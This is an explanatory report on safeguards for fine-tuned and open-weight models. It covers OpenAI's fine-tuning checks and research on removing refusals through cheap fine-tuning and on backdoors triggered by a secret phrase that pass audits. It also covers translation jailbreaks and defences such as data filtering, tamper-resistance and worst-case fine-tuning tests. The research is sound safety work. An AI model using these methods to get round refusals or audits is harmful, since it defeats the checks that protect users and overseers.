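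If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model on its own computers, which takes minutes or hours. The customer chooses the starting model and can adjust a few settings. Training produces a new version and leaves the original unchanged, so OpenAI can stop the job or delete the result without affecting anyone else. OpenAI could also add its own examples to the customer's file, such as refusals of harmful requests.

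OpenAI next tests the trained model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and instructions for illegal acts. If the model fails too many questions in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. An honest firm needs this information to correct its data, but it could also help a dishonest firm adjust its next attempt. No category is specific to biology or hacking. The illegal-acts category presumably covers part of both, but the laboratory firm would still need its own tests, which OpenAI advises anyway.

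The tests can also go wrong. One customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a model had failed after training with exactly the same data and settings as one that had passed. A forum reply said OpenAI had issued a fix. On Azure, customers can pause a job and use the partly trained model, but Microsoft runs a safety evaluation on it first. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the final test by never finishing the job.

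If a customer's model passes, the customer receives a name for it to use in each request in place of the original model's name. The weights stay with OpenAI, which can still filter, log or refuse every request. In its GPT-4o announcement, OpenAI said that it kept running automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. It also told customers that these models "remain entirely under your control", which is hard to accept because a customer can't download the model or keep it running after OpenAI switches it off.

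A fine-tuned model is available only as long as its base model. OpenAI promises on its *Deprecations* page to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act sooner. It set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Retirement works as a recall that needs no cooperation from users, so it would also remove any of those versions that a customer had secretly trained to misbehave.

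### How a small job weakened a model's refusals

Researchers raised safety concerns about fine-tuning within weeks of the service's launch. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the open-weight Llama 2 directly. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the main measure was the share of replies that scored 5, the most harmful.

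A very small fine-tuning job, costing less than a dollar, raised that share for GPT-3.5 Turbo from about 2% to about 90%. None of the test requests had appeared in the training data, so the job had weakened the model's refusals in general. Llama 2 also lost most of its refusals. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, their jobs didn't trigger any of OpenAI's safety measures.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' safety, though less. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular public datasets meant to make models more useful, the share of replies rated most harmful rose from about 5% to between 24% and 32%. For Llama 2, it rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%. A company might fine-tune a model to tutor high-school students without noticing that it had become more likely to answer dangerous questions.

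The arithmetic of training helps to explain this. Let θ be the model's original weights and Δθ the change that training makes to them. Training searches for the Δθ that gives the lowest total, over all the customer's examples, of

−log *p*(answer | request; θ + Δθ),

where *p* is the probability that the retrained model gives the customer's answer to that request. The total falls as the model gets better at reproducing the examples. It contains no penalty for becoming more willing to help with something else. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its earlier safety training, or that practice in being helpful may work against its tendency to refuse.

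In a policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), the same team argued more broadly that a fine-tuning service brings the risks of a hosted model closer to those of an open-weight one, and that policymakers should therefore give less weight to the difference between the two. The argument holds for trained-in refusals, which were as cheap to remove on OpenAI's servers as on a private computer. But the provider of a hosted model still has its filters and logs, and can close the user's account.

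The experiments are also three years old, and both models are obsolete. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. A model that complied with nine out of ten prohibited requests would presumably fail the tests OpenAI now runs after training.

### Why screening the data is not enough

Better screening would have stopped the crudest of these jobs. Three widely used moderation tools missed most of the openly harmful training data, but GPT-4 flagged all of it when Qi and colleagues used it as a judge. They then prepared another small dataset that neither the tools nor GPT-4 flagged, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost nearly as many of its refusals after training on it as it had with the openly harmful data. The harmless public datasets contained nothing for a filter to find. In such cases the problem shows up only in the trained model, so the provider has to test the model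 as well as screen the training data.

Tests after training can also miss harmful behaviour, because a customer can train a model to refuse as usual unless a request contains a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues built such a model to see whether it would escape an audit. It gave most-harmful replies to about 4% of test requests without the phrase and 63% with it. A provider that didn't know the phrase would probably have approved the model. A filter on the model's replies could still catch the harmful ones, because it checks each reply as the model produces it, whether or not the provider knows the phrase.

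The provider can also intervene during training. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the customer's data. When that data was openly harmful, this cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of most-harmful replies from 92% to 23%. With one of the harmless datasets, the share fell only from 32% to about 20%. In both cases, the model was far safer before fine-tuning.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, 2025) describes a more thorough, automated inspection, in which an AI agent examines the training data, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and gives the job a risk score. Egler ran more than 1,400 audits on five harmless jobs and eight kinds of attack that basic moderation of the data can't detect. With the best set of tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless jobs.

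Even a 1% rate of false alarms is high for a busy service. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 jobs are hostile. The agent would catch about 56 of them and miss 44. It would also flag about 999 of the 99,900 honest jobs, so only around one flag in 19 would point to an attacker. A provider could reasonably use such a flag to start a human review, but shouldn't close an account because of it. Toh and Jain's argument that a provider can detect deliberate attempts to remove safeguards therefore needs qualifying, because the provider has the access to detect them but will still miss some.

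### SLDR: repairing the model after training

A provider could also repair every fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, without deciding who is an attacker. In October, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to do this in *SLDR* (selective layers recovery and dynamic routing). They assume an attacker who can upload data but can't see or edit the weights. The attacker hides harmful examples among ordinary ones, hoping to get a model that does its official job well but no longer refuses harmful requests. The provider has full access to the model and keeps a small collection of harmful requests paired with safe answers.

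A language model processes text in a series of layers, and some layers affect refusals much more than others. Before the customer's fine-tuning, the provider slightly strengthens and weakens each layer in turn and counts how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to "kill time". It selects the layer that raises refusals most when strengthened and the one that lowers them most. After the customer's fine-tuning, the provider trains a small add-on for those two layers, using 100 of its safe answers.

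The add-on would make the model worse at the customer's task if it ran all the time, so a router switches it on only for suspicious requests. The router turns each request into a list of numbers, *r*, taken from inside the model. It compares *r* with the corresponding lists for known harmful requests, *h*, and known harmless ones, *b*. The score is the average, over all the reference pairs, of

cos(*r*, *h*) − cos(*r*, *b*),

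where cos is a standard measure of similarity that reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If a request has an average similarity of 0.62 to the harmful examples and 0.55 to the harmless ones, its score is 0.07. Any score above zero switches the add-on on.

Zhang and colleagues tested SLDR mainly on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The customer's task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, and harmful examples made up 0% to 20% of the training data. Without a defence, an average of 11.5% of the model's replies to harmful requests were unsafe. SLDR reduced this to 0.08%, while accuracy on the film reviews stayed at about 92%. When all of the training data was harmful, 0.2% of replies were unsafe with SLDR and 36.7% without it. The router added less than 0.02 seconds to each reply.

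The add-on may matter more than the choice of layers. On another model, Mistral 7B, 49.4% of replies were unsafe with no defence, compared with 0.1% when Zhang and colleagues trained the two selected layers and 0.2% when they trained the other layers instead.

SLDR did much worse against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. When Zhang and colleagues translated harmful requests into Zulu, 61.5% of the replies were unsafe with SLDR, compared with 66.8% for the original Llama model before any fine-tuning. SLDR can restore refusals that the customer's training removed, but it does little about weaknesses the original model already had.

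Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test much larger models, or attackers who write harmful requests that the router would classify as harmless. The router separated harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, but the test was easy because the harmless ones came from a collection of news stories. The laboratory assistant's customers might ask legitimate questions about pathogens, which the router could confuse with dangerous requests. Either those customers would get more refusals, or the provider would have to raise the threshold and let more harmful requests through.

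A provider could use SLDR only for models that it runs itself, because anyone who had the weights could leave the add-on out.

### OpenAI closes the service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform. It immediately barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI shuts down the base models they were built on.

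OpenAI explained the shutdown in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that writing a good prompt had become cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Some customers suspected other motives. One wondered in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* whether OpenAI was trying to save money, and complained that the change removed much of the appeal of using its services.

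Customers who used reinforcement fine-tuning could lose their models more than two months before the final deadline for new fine-tuning jobs. In this method, described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training favours the high-scoring ones. It worked only with o4-mini, and OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026.

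Customers can't simply repeat the training on a newer model. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, but its guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only GPT-4.1 models, so the customer has to try to get the same behavior from a prompt. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer who had trained GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing would go to waste when OpenAI retired it. Another expected six months' warning, the notice OpenAI normally promises. Notice gives a company time to rebuild its product, but OpenAI doesn't give the company the weights it paid to train.

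### What other providers offer

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared the fine-tuning offers and released weights of eight AI companies. It listed hosted fine-tuning only for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Google let customers fine-tune several Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable at the time. Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, a small and much older model, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

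As of May 2026, Google and Amazon still offered fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude to business customers, according to Sawers. Three weeks before OpenAI announced the closure, Microsoft expanded its own fine-tuning service, making it possible to train o4-mini from at least 13 Azure regions at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's timetable applies to its own platform, so a customer might be able to continue with an OpenAI model on Azure for a while, but would still depend on a provider that can retire the model.

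| Company | What customers could retrain in November 2025 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini on its servers; gpt-oss as a download | No new hosted jobs from 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Five Gemini models on its servers; Gemma as a download | Hosted service still open in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Amazon still offered Claude fine-tuning in May 2026 |
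| Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai | Their leading models, as downloads | Z.ai has since released newer weights, including GLM-5.3 |
| xAI and Alibaba | Less advanced models, as downloads | None noted |

The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning protections designed to survive further training, in any of the downloadable models.

Offering only older models for fine-tuning limits the damage from malicious fine-tuning, because the attacker ends up with a less capable model. It also makes the service less useful to honest customers, who may find that a newer model does their task better without any training. By 2026, OpenAI's customers could use GPT-5.5 but could fine-tune only the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini.

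### The customer's way out

OpenAI had full control over the laboratory firm's model, and the firm suffered the effects of a commercial decision unrelated to its conduct. The firm could have followed every rule and still lost a model its product needed.

The firm still has its file of examples and can use them to train an open-weight model, either on its own hardware or through a service such as Tinker, whose users can download what they train. No provider could then retire the model. To a company that has just had to rebuild its product, that may matter more than having a somewhat better hosted model.

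The move also makes the firm responsible for checks that OpenAI used to do. Training on the firm's protocols could weaken the model's refusals even though the protocols are harmless, as training on harmless public datasets did with Llama 2. The firm should test the model with prohibited requests before and after training, include examples of refusals in the training data, and put a filter in its own service.

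A customer who wants a model without refusals can make the same move and skip all of these precautions. Closing the service stops that customer from starting new jobs at OpenAI, but OpenAI also loses the chance to notice, through the training file, the tests or the account, what the customer is trying to build.

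## Evo 2: leaving dangerous data out of training

If a customer trains a downloaded model on their own computers, any protection has to be in the weights already. One way to build it in is to leave certain material out of the original training data, so that the model never gains the ability that worries its developer. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences, did this with viruses.

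### What Evo 2 does and what it never saw

Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it reads DNA instead of text. Given a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, it predicts the next letter. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 with partners including Stanford University and NVIDIA. The larger version has 40 billion parameters, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, and can read a million letters at once.

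Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model learned several abilities without separate training. It can predict which changes to the human gene BRCA1 matter for breast cancer, and it can write DNA that resembles the genome of a small bacterium. Anyone can download the weights, code and training data.

Similar abilities could help someone alter a dangerous virus. After consulting outside experts, the developers left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. They kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. The exclusion is broad enough to cover viruses that only discolor tulip petals as well as those that cause pandemics, but it meant the developers didn't have to judge how dangerous each virus is.

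Training the model to refuse would not have suited Evo 2. Its users enter a stretch of DNA rather than a question, which gives the model very little information for deciding whether to refuse. Users could easily have switched off a separate filter on its output.

### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

A model that refuses to discuss a subject has usually learned the facts first and then learned to refuse questions about them. Fine-tuning only has to undo the refusals, so the training examples don't need to contain the facts. This is why Qi and colleagues could remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals so cheaply.

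If the model never learned the facts, fine-tuning has to teach them, which requires a good collection of the missing material, the computing power to train on it, and some way to check what the model has learned. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory assistant runs on a model that has never read about a certain dangerous pathogen. A student who fine-tunes it on unrelated chemistry questions might still accidentally weaken its refusals, but it would learn nothing about the pathogen.

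The advantage is limited because a model that has learned a lot of general biology already has much of what it needs to learn the rest quickly. How long the protection lasts therefore depends partly on how hard the missing data is to find.

### How the developers tested the exclusion

Brixi and colleagues first measured how well Evo 2 predicts the DNA of the excluded viruses. They used perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability *p*_i to the letter that actually comes at position *i*, the perplexity over *n* letters is

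exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*_i).

Evo 2's perplexity was high on viruses that infect eukaryotes, which means it predicted their genomes badly. A model that always gave the right letter a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that guessed evenly among the four letters of DNA would have a perplexity of 4.

Evo 2 can tell harmful mutations from harmless ones in many organisms because it usually assigns a lower probability to a sequence when a mutation damages the protein. But for proteins from viruses that infect humans, the Evo 2 paper found no correlation between the model's probabilities and laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked.

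Finally, the researchers tried to get Evo 2 to produce proteins from human viruses. Its outputs matched the real sequences about as well as random sequences would.

The developers did not train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included, so nobody can say exactly how much ability the exclusion removed. But Evo 2 did well on bacterial and human proteins, so the missing data is the most likely reason it failed on viral ones. A controlled comparison on a different kind of model supports this. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained matching models with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins while largely preserving their performance on others, and the effect grew with model size.

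Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2 in the form they released, and they warn that further training for a specific task may get around the data exclusion. Later fine-tuning studies, which Maiwald and colleagues review and extend, found that such exclusions don't stop someone who has the missing data.

### Deep Ignorance: the same idea in a language model

A language model's training data is much harder to filter than a collection of genomes. Each genome in a database carries the name of its organism, but a fact about a pathogen can appear in a textbook, a news story or a forum post. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could still work. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied what they left out.

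The filtering was meant to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and keep everything else. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two listed technical terms, which removed about 8% of the main collection. A milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

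To measure the effect of filtering without handling real weapons knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of related but less harmful biology. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

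O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once) of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

The difference between filtering and circuit breaking, the main alternative in the study, was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on Wikipedia articles soon undid it, but didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of those topics. So a company that fine-tunes a filtered model for ordinary work is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

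Leaving data out of training may not stop a determined user. The 300 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the number used in the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, noting that the biology test and its companion datasets cost their makers more than $200,000. This argument is reasonable for expertise scattered across specialist writing, but it's much weaker for biological sequence models because, as Maiwald and colleagues note, most of the relevant data is already public.

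Filtering also failed when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. An agent with web search could find such passages itself, so a filtered model inside a tool like OpenClaw may have access to much of what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could run the same search, which limits what the model adds. Their reply holds for a single fact, but less so for a job that involves finding and combining dozens of them.

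Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied passages, so it helps where filtering is weak. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

Filtering seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They argue that a model needs precise information to answer a technical question, and that this information comes from a small share of its training data. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, needs no such information. A toymaker could not make Kumma suitable for children just by choosing a model whose developer had removed offensive web pages.

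### Training a model to resist retraining

Filtering has to happen before the main training, and most developers of specialised products don't do that training themselves. A method that could make a finished model harder to tamper with would be useful to many more of them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed one called TAR.

TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, sees how much of the safeguard is left, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

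λ₁ · (harm after a simulated attack on θ) + λ₂ · (loss of ordinary ability in θ).

λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two aims. Without the second term, the developer could meet the objective by replacing the weights with noise, which would make the model safe but useless.

TAR is designed to resist attackers who can do only a limited amount of fine-tuning, such as 500 steps. Someone who could repeat much of the original training could build a model without safeguards anyway. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including some not used in its training, and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

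Later evaluations were less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and two other teams had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that existing methods of this type, including TAR, fail under systematic testing. They also proved that a broad class of methods that slow retraining, including one of their own, can't stop an attacker who knows enough about them.

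A developer using TAR has to prepare for attacks before release, but an attacker can study the published weights for years and choose a method the developer didn't train the model to resist. Rosati and colleagues still see a use for slowing retraining when nobody is attacking, because it may prevent someone from weakening a safeguard by accident.

### Weights that need a key

Weights that work well only with a secret key are meant to stop a different person. *ModelLock* (2024) describes one such design and assumes that this person has a leaked or stolen copy of the model but not the key.

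According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), fine-tuning also degraded earlier locks of this kind, even when an authorised owner did it, because those designs treated the locked weights as fixed. The paper's design confines authorised training to a small set of important weights, which serve as the key and stay inside a protected part of the processor.

A key limits who can get good results from the model, but not what key holders do with it. The developer removes that limit by giving everyone the key, and creates a vetted-access scheme by giving it only to approved people.

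In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Apple researchers Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model that anyone can run but few have the computing resources to retrain. They replace a large component in each layer with a long chain of small ones that gives nearly the same output. A longer chain takes more memory to train because the computer has to store each intermediate result to work out how to adjust the weights, whereas when only running the model it can discard each result as soon as it has used it.

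This method needs no secret. Sakamoto and colleagues assume that attackers know exactly how the lock works but have far less money than it would take to rebuild the model. They define the strength of a lock by a factor κ (kappa), such that

cost of retraining the locked model ≥ κ · cost of retraining the original.

In a hypothetical example, if a job costs $1,000 on the original and κ is 10, it costs at least $10,000 on the locked version. None of the attacks Sakamoto and colleagues tried made retraining cheap again, including an attempt to convert the chains back into ordinary components. The lock relies largely on memory, so the limit Rosati and colleagues proved may not apply to it. But other teams will need to attack the lock before anyone can rely on it.

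Even a strong lock of this kind can be defeated if one attacker pays the $10,000 and publishes an unlocked copy, which works out at $10 per person if 1,000 people use it. The lock also doesn't stop users from supplying facts in a prompt, since answering a prompt only involves running the model. Honest users pay the higher price for every fine-tuning job, including a hospital that only wants the model to use its own terminology.

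### What filtering costs

A developer has to choose which data to filter out before training and can't easily correct that choice afterwards. If the Arc Institute decided it had left out too much data, it would have to train Evo 2 further or start again. If it had left out too little, releasing a better-filtered version wouldn't change the copies people already had.

Filtering also takes useful abilities away from legitimate researchers. Evo 2 can't help a scientist work out which mutations matter in a new strain of flu, and the exclusion equally affects people who study diseases of crops and livestock. Experts with their own data, including hostile ones, may be able to train the ability back in. Filtering most reliably restrains people who lack the data or skill to do that. A capable model would help those people most, so filtering still has some value, at least until somebody shares a retrained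 copy.

More precise filters might preserve more of the useful data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a long biology paper need not be excluded from training because of one paragraph. According to Maiwald and colleagues' summary of the results, the filter's effect grew with model size in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

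It's also unclear how many dangerous abilities a developer can separate from useful ones. Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the Tinker training service and publishes open-weight models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it is interested in reducing dangerous capabilities that rely on specialised knowledge. It is considering data curation and further training, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". Hacking, by contrast, draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, so a model could probably learn much of it from code that no developer would want to leave out.

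### Keeping the ability for approved users

A developer could avoid part of the drawbacks of filtering by making two versions, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for approved users. Training two separate models roughly doubles the training cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both versions from a single training run. The model has a small added module for each sensitive subject. Text on that subject always updates its module and only sometimes updates the main part of the model, which general text trains. The developer removes the modules to make the public version.

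Roland and colleagues tested removable modules on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, which stood in for a company's private code. In a model with 800 million parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the data. The method could produce five different versions for a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. A separate experiment compared a single module with filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the removed ability fell further behind as the models grew.

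There is less evidence on durability. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing abilities with only about half a million tokens of further training, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of those abilities.

The company EvolutionaryScale already divides access in a similar way by offering separate models. It provides its protein model, ESM3, through a hosted service and lets academic researchers download a smaller version, ESM3-open. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for the open version excludes a large set of viral proteins. A virologist who needs more than the open version offers has to use the hosted service, which EvolutionaryScale can monitor and withdraw.

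Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a general scheme of this kind in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They sort tools into four levels of risk. Developers would release in full only the tools at the lowest level, and users of the others would have to show that they were legitimate. The checks would be lighter for a hosted tool than for a download, because the host can see how people use it. Carter and Butchello want clear, consistent criteria so that the scheme is fair to researchers at small or little-known institutions. They also want funders to help pay for hosting, which many academic developers couldn't afford.

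A filtered model is hard to place in such a scheme. As released, Evo 2 is poor at working with human viruses, but that is weak evidence of what it could do after a user fine-tunes it. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a policy article from July 2026, argues that before a model spreads, evaluators should consider what it might gain from additional biological data. That would mean a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer retrains its own model to find out how dangerous others could make it.

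### Controlling the missing data

If a filter fails against people who have the missing data, restricting access to that data should keep the filter effective for longer. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. Their models needed data on a virus family to predict its proteins well, and didn't readily learn to do so from data on other families. The researchers suggest that developers may need to combine filtering with control over access to the models or the data.

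*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 policy paper in *Science*, proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of control for such data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on these proposals, told Axios that developers have no expert guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so some make their best guess about what to exclude. She wants legitimate researchers to have access but does not want people to download the data anonymously, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

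GISAID, a widely used database of virus genomes, offers one precedent for restricting access to data. It asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. But registration is a light check, and nobody can recall data or model weights once they are published. New restrictions would do little to limit access to the many viral genomes already online, but they could do more for experimental results that laboratories have yet to publish.

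## gpt-oss, Inkling and DeepSeek: testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

A developer can't recall published weights, and anyone who wants to misuse them can retrain the model first. The release decision should therefore be based on the most dangerous version that someone else could realistically make. The developer can find that version by running a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it retrains its own model as an attacker would before releasing it.

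OpenAI tested gpt-oss as if its safeguards were gone in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab ran a more limited test of this kind on its model Inkling in 2026. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy requiring it to test downloadable models without the filters that protect its hosted service. All three developers also ask how much a new model adds to what people can already download.

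### A refusal can hide an ability

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the rate at which an open-weight model refuses unsafe requests describes only the released version. Developers had mainly used this rate to estimate possible harm. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it always refused, while human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI retrained the model, it did better than the experts.

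### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change this. Under the framework, a model's biological capability is High if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

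The study assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised training data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. It also assumes the attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because anyone who could wouldn't need to download it.

OpenAI retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with reinforcement learning, as in its reinforcement fine-tuning service. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left the model's general ability intact. OpenAI then trained the model to do as well as possible at biology tasks, using a web browser, and at hacking tasks, using a command line. Few outside attackers could have matched this attempt, because OpenAI used the same training system as for its own reasoning models. OpenAI kept the retrained weights private and published only an outline of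 the method.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks two questions about the results. The first is whether attackers could train gpt-oss to the High level in either area, which is the absolute risk. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology, which is the marginal risk. The answers can differ, because a dangerous model may add little to what is already available, and the best open-weight model in its field may not be very dangerous.

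### What the retrained gpt-oss could do

Wallace and colleagues judged absolute risk by comparing the retrained model with OpenAI o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from o3 by bypassing its safeguards. They judged marginal risk in biology by comparing gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests.

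| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, often by little |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

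Retraining clearly improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Retraining hardly helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching a private copy of source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

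OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either area. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The finding on marginal risk is stronger than the one on absolute risk. Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model and tested its rivals as published, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The finding on absolute risk had less room for error. The study's summary puts the retrained model below o3, but the two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology a month earlier, so the High level was not far off.

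The study may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. The training sets were fairly small, and the tools around the model were simple. OpenAI didn't try restoring the hazardous biology material it had filtered out of the original training data. It had also roughly halved several other biology datasets, but this had no obvious effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose training data had no such cut.

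### Inkling: a narrower test and more outside testers

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model that accepts text, images and audio. At the end of the month, it explained how it had assessed Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models then available, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

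The company's own tests covered hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the model could put such knowledge to use. The company also tested ordinary misuse, and paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous hacking and weapons abilities. Apollo Research tested for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as scheming and sabotage. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss examined a much narrower range of risks, but in more depth.

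For its fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines made versions of Inkling with their refusals suppressed (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). This measures what the model can already do when it stops refusing. OpenAI had gone further by training gpt-oss to be better at dangerous tasks. An attacker who trained Inkling that way with good data might make it more capable at those tasks than the study found.

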